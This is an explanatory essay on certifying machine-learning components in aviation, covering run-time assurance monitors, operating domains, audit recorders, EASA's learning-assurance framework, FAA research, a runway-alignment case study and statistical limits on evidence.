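*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced control systems, until engineers can prove enough about networks directly. Its examples of success are Auto GCAS and Auto ACAS, which take over when a pilot is about to hit the ground or another aircraft. Neither contains machine learning, and both treat the human pilot as the "untrusted component".

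### Independent sensors, a safe fallback and enough time

Cofer asked in 2020 whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues examine this question in detail in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023). They accept that the evidence for run-time assurance in aviation is compelling, but doubt that it transfers easily to learned components.

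A monitor needs trustworthy information that does not depend on the network. GPS can supply this for a centreline whose location is already in a database, but it cannot detect a person who has walked onto the runway. The aircraft would have less need of the network if a simpler sensor could reliably find that person, but without such a sensor, the monitor has nothing to check the network's answer against.

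Adding more cameras may not make a system safer. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) study a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft straight after touchdown. It has three cameras, each with its own network and a filter for abnormal images. The network they examined had learned from simulated images taken in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under overcast skies, but its error score at night was about four to six times its score in the other conditions. If all three networks shared this weakness, they would all become less accurate in the dark, and agreement between them would be poor evidence that they were right.

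Some monitors are designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Fenn and colleagues point out that many of these monitors are themselves learned, so engineers have to assure a second network. Dangerous inputs can also look familiar, and it is hard to specify a monitor for situations nobody has foreseen.

The fallback must also be safe. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but an aircraft in the air needs another way to fly or land. Fenn and colleagues say a reduced "limp home" capability may be enough in some situations, depending partly on how often the system will need it. Switching to the backup can also be hazardous if it behaves differently from the network or takes over too late.

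Under current practice, the learned component still needs at least level C assurance if the monitor, switch and backup need level A. The monitor must correctly detect all of the component's failure conditions in all operating conditions, and none of those failures may disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think isolation could prevent the component from disabling the monitor, but they find it unclear whether a learned component can meet the other two requirements.

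These objections reduce the number of cases where Goodloe's suggestion applies, but they do not refute it, since he limits it to "some cases". The taxiing demonstration had a measurable safety property, three independent ways to estimate it and a simple fallback, but many perception tasks lack at least one of these.

### What Goodloe says about operating limits

Another safeguard is to restrict a learned component to approved operating conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. Goodloe does not develop a detailed approach to this in his 2022 paper or in the Copilot work. He gives the geofence as an example of a limit that a monitor can check, and he advises engineers to concentrate on systems for which they have actionable specifications. That advice concerns which systems to build rather than the conditions in which they may operate. NASA has also published recommendations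 on runtime assurance, for which Goodloe is credited as a reviewer but not as an author.

Goodloe's argument suggests, although he doesn't say so himself, that an operating limit is a dependable safeguard only if something trustworthy can detect when the aircraft breaks it. "Daylight only" meets this test, since a clock and the aircraft's position are enough to calculate whether the sun is up. "Only when the runway markings are clear" is harder to monitor, because judging the markings is itself a perception task. Fenn and colleagues likewise doubt that engineers can completely define the operating domain of a perception function.

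Even a perfect operating limit doesn't prevent errors within it. A network restricted to daylight can still misread a daytime image. The restriction narrows the range of situations engineers have to consider, but it doesn't define the right answer in any of them.

### Recorders and independent audits

Goodloe also supports flight recorders for learned systems. *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, which he wrote in 2021 with Falco, Shneiderman and 17 others from government, industry and universities, proposes audits based on three principles: developers assess risks before deployment, systems keep an audit trail, and operators follow the rules of each jurisdiction. The proposal covers cars, medical devices and financial trading as well as aircraft.

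The audit trail is modelled on aviation's "black box", which records what a system did and the circumstances around it. The co-authors want recorders to capture near misses as well as accidents, and they favour mandatory publication of anonymised data. They note that in aviation, disclosing individual incident reports is voluntary and the public sees only approved analyses of the combined data. They also stress that to explain an accident, investigators have to interpret the recording alongside witness testimony and physical evidence.

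They look to insurers, courts and government agencies for enforcement. An insurer could refuse to cover a system without a risk assessment and continuous logs. Courts could treat an audit as part of the care they expect from a company, and regulators could fine or shut down companies that do not comply. This approach follows financial auditing, in which independent auditors check companies against common accounting rules.

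In his own 2022 paper, Goodloe calls a recorder for learned systems sound engineering practice, useful for investigating accidents and improving later versions. But he says it does not really improve the assurance process, since an authority has to decide whether an aircraft is safe before any accident happens.

He is similarly cautious about other kinds of explanation. Technical details about a network's internal operation can help developers fix it, but he finds their effect on assurance unclear. Explanations for users are meant to increase trust. If a driverless car suddenly changed lanes several times and left the motorway, for example, its passengers would want to know whether it was avoiding a pothole or malfunctioning. Goodloe says that people often misplace their trust, and that it matters more for a safety-critical system to be trustworthy than to be trusted.

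The audit proposal includes checks before deployment, but the specifications needed for these checks were missing. Falco and colleagues want auditors to apply rules with only two outcomes, compliant or non-compliant. They also call for minimum specifications for highly automated systems, like a building code, but acknowledge that nobody had yet developed them.

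## How regulators and industry approach the same problem

Goodloe wrote in 2022 that civil aviation had no regulatory guidance for assuring AI that does not behave predictably at certification. No rules were finished by then, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the FAA's counterpart in the EU, had opened draft guidance on some machine-learning applications to consultation in April 2021, as Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues recount in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024). By 2023 EASA was applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for design features that existing rules don't cover.

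General rules have taken longer. EASA's were still a proposal in September 2026, and according to a July report for the FAA, the FAA and NASA were considering an alternative route for learned components.

### Learning assurance at EASA

EASA starts from nearly the same premise as Goodloe. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) accepts that requirements passed down from system to component may not fully describe what a learned component does, and that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and training. Goodloe concludes that engineers should concentrate on functions they can specify, whereas EASA asks for learning assurance, which is evidence about the data, the training and the trained model.

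The agency developed the idea with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds vision systems for aircraft and so has a commercial interest in a workable route to approval. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and verification coming up the other. EASA and Daedalean added a second dip for data and learning, which turns the V into a W. For a camera system that looks for other aircraft, one of their use cases, the steps would be roughly these:

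1. Engineers allocate requirements to the network, for example how far away it should detect an aircraft and how often it may miss one.
2. They collect and label images, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. Before training, they choose the performance measures, the candidate designs and the method for selecting among them.
4. They train the candidates and compare them on the validation set.
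5. They run the selected network on the test set to estimate how well it will do on unseen images, and pass its failures to the safety assessment.
6. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, which usually differs from the one used for training.
7. They check its timing, memory use and accuracy again, because the conversion may have changed its answers.
8. They independently verify that the data met the requirements and that the team used it correctly throughout.
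9. They verify the whole system against its requirements, as in conventional development.

The fifth step depends on keeping the test set out of training. If a team tries 20 networks on the same test images and keeps the best, that network's score will partly reflect luck. Cima and colleagues therefore warn that uncontrolled comparisons on the test set can invalidate any guarantee about generalisation (performance on unseen inputs).

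A claim about unseen inputs also needs defined limits. EASA asks applicants to declare an operational design domain, show that their data represents it, and provide evidence that the system works safely within it. Cima and colleagues also consider it essential to check that inputs in service resemble the data identified during development.

The runway-alignment networks that Paul and colleagues describe show how much the choice of data matters. The scores below are average squared errors over the network's two outputs, so lower is better.

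| Training images | Error on afternoon images | Error on night images |
|---|---|---|
| Afternoon only | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Night only | 71.1 | 21.6 |
| Morning, afternoon, night and overcast | 3.7 | 15.7 |

A rule that training data must cover every lighting condition in the domain would have ruled out the first network for night use. The network trained on all conditions is even better at night than the one trained only at night. Nobody had to define a runway in terms of pixels to get this improvement, which is good evidence that requirements on data are useful. But the table doesn't show whether an error of 15.7 is safe. That depends on how far the aircraft is allowed to stray, which its requirements must specify.

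### From concept papers to rules

EASA classifies AI by its relationship to the person using it. Level 1 systems assist people. Level 2 systems can decide or act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on AI trustworthiness, a set of detailed specifications. EASA says they respond to the EU's AI Act and that it intends to extend them later to other parts of aviation. They cover Levels 1 and 2. For now they cover only supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists the FAA, Boeing and Thales among the members of the group that helped develop them.

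Comments on the proposal closed on 10 March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had yet to respond to them, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, including operations where the human user is remote or absent.

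Adding reinforcement learning need not conflict with Goodloe's position, because whether a function has a specification does not depend on how it was trained. Boeing's collision-avoidance network was trained with reinforcement learning, and engineers could still require it to keep 2,000 metres from other aircraft. Level 3 is harder to reconcile with his argument because it removes the person who might notice a wrong answer, so a monitor or some other part of the system has to do so.

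### The FAA's roadmap and research

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in August 2024. Paul and colleagues, most of them at GE Aerospace, cite it for the point that developers should use existing standards where they can. They also cite it for the points that the algorithm a network learns from its data serves as low-level requirements, and that engineers cannot always identify parts of a network and trace them to requirements. These points are close to Goodloe's remark that "the data is the algorithm".

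Two recent research reports for the FAA look for ways to solve this problem, though neither is a rule. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, published in June 2026, covers work from September 2021 to September 2024. It assesses run-time assurance and other ways to reduce risk, and recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

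The July report, by Paul and colleagues, tries out an approach called Overarching Properties. Instead of following a prescribed process, an applicant argues that a product has three properties:

- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want.
- Correctness: the product does what the definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

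This suits learned components because an applicant does not have to link each neuron to a requirement. The applicant could instead make a different kind of convincing argument that the network does its job without causing harm. Conventional parts of the same aircraft could still go through DO-178C.

### A level A argument for runway alignment

Paul and colleagues apply the properties to their three-camera system for keeping an aircraft straight after touchdown. They assume level A to give the argument a hard test. The cameras are on the nose and both wings, and each feeds a separate unit with its own filter and network. Each network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the runway. The flight management system combines the three estimates and commands the autopilot.

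The researchers worked from hazards down to the network and looked for a safeguard against each kind of failure.

| Failure | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| An image is slightly tilted, stretched or noisy, and the network misreads it | Training data must include all known natural variations that can affect the output |
| An image is unlike the training data | The input filter blocks it |
| The network misreads an ordinary image | The flight management system compares three units and announces a failure if all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles |

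The third failure led the researchers to revise the innocuity argument. They realised that a unit cannot catch its own mistake on an ordinary image, because it has no other source of information. The revised argument therefore lets a later part of the system provide the protection. This result is useful because that safeguard would not be found by analysing the network alone.

The safeguard has gaps, however. A mistake that all three networks share raises no alarm. At ten cycles per second, an aircraft rolling at 60 metres per second would travel 60 metres during the ten-cycle wait before an alarm. One version of the system has no human supervisor, and the requirement does not specify what the aircraft should do after the alarm.

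The researchers have also not supplied the evidence a real applicant would need. The network learned from simulated images of one runway, shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels. All the images came from a camera on the right wing, so there is no data for the other two positions. The main requirement is that the system "shall compute the angle" between aircraft and runway, but it sets no limit on the error. Paul and colleagues present their requirements as examples, and say that several challenging questions must be answered before anyone can rigorously validate the arguments.

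Goodloe's papers predate this work, but his argument applies to it. Innocuity depends on identifying every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable outcome. Goodloe says that engineers can deduce undesired behaviour from a precise specification. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove mathematically that a list of failures is complete for non-deterministic systems in real-world environments.

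On the other hand, runway alignment is easier to specify than bird recognition. If θ is the true angle and N(x) the network's estimate from image x, engineers could require

|N(x) − θ| ≤ 1 degree.

Surveying equipment or a simulator can measure θ, so a tester can know the correct answer for any image taken at a known position. Engineers still couldn't prove that the requirement holds for every possible image, because no formula defines which images show a runway at angle θ. Perception tasks that measure something physical therefore fall between Goodloe's two classes, since engineers can test their requirements but not prove that they hold.

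### Can statistics replace a specification?

EASA's approach relies heavily on evidence from data. This evidence can be very strong for modest claims, and its limits are easy to calculate. If a component fails at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of no failures in T hours is e^(−λT). This probability falls below 5 per cent when T exceeds about 3/λ. The table applies the formula to the FAA's targets and to a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

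| Failure class | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | less than a day |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | about five weeks |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

These figures assume that conditions stay the same and that nobody changes the component. Retraining a network would restart the count. Test images provide even less evidence. The runway network had 26,396 test images, and a perfect score on that many independent images would support only the claim that its error rate is below about one in 8,800.

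Nobody has measured a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ for conventional software either, which is why aviation relies on requirements, traceability and disciplined development for it. A defender of learning assurance can point this out, but those methods depend on precise requirements, which a perception network lacks. The comparison therefore supports Goodloe as much as EASA.

A better reply is that the network doesn't have to meet the target alone. EASA wants evidence about the network to inform the safety assessment of the whole system, where monitors and backups can make up for some of its errors. Engineers then need to know how often the network fails and whether the monitors and backups would fail at the same time. Paul and colleagues still list working out how often the network fails as an open problem, along with how to test efficiently whether a data set represents a complex environment. EASA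 has sponsored research on representative data, generalisation and robustness for the same reason.

Statistical evidence can therefore replace a functional specification where the rest of the aircraft tolerates a known rate of error, but not where a network's mistakes would be catastrophic and nothing else can catch them.

### Why industry would start with less critical uses

The same arithmetic supports starting with uses where failure has minor effects. The required evidence is feasible to gather there, and engineers gain experience with real inputs. In their research, Paul and colleagues worked on a level D example before the level A one. EASA likewise wants the assurance effort to match the risk. For tools used by approved organisations, it suggests that formal qualification may be unnecessary if someone fully and independently verifies the output. An AI system that writes proofs for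 a trusted checker would be a good candidate for this approach.

A system with low autonomy can still be highly critical, though. Paul and colleagues assume level A for their runway system whether or not a human can override it, because a failure could be catastrophic in either case.

Industry is also writing a common process for developing aviation products that contain machine learning. SAE's G-34 committee and its European partner, EUROCAE's working group WG-114, are responsible for the joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Goodloe mentioned the SAE committee in 2022 and warned that significant technical barriers remained. A shared process can help companies and authorities agree on what evidence to produce, but each applicant will still have to state what its own component should do.

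Goodloe sorts projects by whether a function has an actionable specification, not by how much harm a failure could do, as in the gradual approach. A learned fuel-management system might pass his test despite being highly critical, and a camera that points out nearby aircraft to the pilot might fail it. The two approaches conflict less than these examples suggest, because his paper is about safety-critical systems. The difficulty comes when a company wants to move a perception network from an advisory role to a critical one. Performing well as an advisory system does not provide the missing specification, and the table shows how slowly flight hours accumulate towards the stricter targets.

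### Does an explanation add assurance?

EASA calls explainability a foundation concept of its framework. The concept covers a system's purpose, limits and assumptions as well as the reasons for individual outputs, and the level of detail should suit the situation. Goodloe doubts that explanations improve assurance, and says that anyone who promises them should first be asked "explain what and to who?"

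EASA has a good case for explanations in systems that advise people. Suppose a traffic detector warns a pilot and marks the part of the image that triggered the warning. The pilot can look there and see whether it is an aircraft or a smudge on the lens. The pilot's response affects how well the whole system works, so an explanation that improves that response can make the flight safer. One finalist in a competition at EASA's September 2026 conference was a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options. The crew makes the final decision, and the company intends them to be able to trace the system's reasoning.

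But someone would have to test whether pilots make better decisions with the explanation, because a plausible explanation of a wrong answer could lead to worse ones. EASA recognises that operators may trust a system too much or too little, which is close to Goodloe's point that trust is often misplaced.

Engineers can use explanations differently, to look for faults in a network. An explanation showing that a runway network was following the edge of a shadow would reveal a serious fault. Finding no such fault in a sample of images would be much weaker evidence, because the next image might produce one. Cima and colleagues were also cautious here, setting out to identify gaps in learning assurance that explanation techniques could fill, "if any". At Level 3 there may be no user to read an explanation in time, which removes much of the case for explaining individual outputs during flight.

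### Could a network hold a pilot's licence?

Authorities certify an aircraft's computers and license its pilots. Since machine learning often takes over work that people used to do, some researchers have proposed licensing the learned component. Goodloe considers the idea reasonable on its face, because licensing exams already have a documented list of skills and procedures.

The proposal also avoids the problem of specification. Authorities let human pilots land aircraft after they demonstrate their skill, even though nobody has defined a runway in pixels for them. Authorities could test a network on millions of simulated landings, far more than any person could complete, and every exact copy would have the same abilities.

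Goodloe objects that the exam is only part of how people qualify. Many licences have a minimum age, meant to ensure some maturity. Candidates may also spend years in an apprenticeship, where mentors see how they handle critical and chaotic situations, and those who cannot cope leave. He says researchers do not understand well enough which life experiences produce maturity, how they help in abnormal situations, or what a mentor's judgement contributes. Until they do, nobody can set an equivalent test for a network. He considers this a valuable subject for research, but not yet a basis for approval.

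For example, an examiner who tested the afternoon-trained runway network only on afternoon landings would have had no warning of its errors at night. Human pilots need night training too, but examiners have long experience of how human skills carry over to new situations and where they fail, and much less experience of this with networks. Identical copies of a network also share its weaknesses, so one gap in the exam could affect a whole fleet.

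EASA's framework includes something similar to the checks pilots undergo after they qualify. EASA asks how operators will detect declining performance, changes in the incoming data and unexpected behaviour once a system is in service. These checks add to the evidence required before approval, whereas a licence based on an exam would replace part of that evidence.
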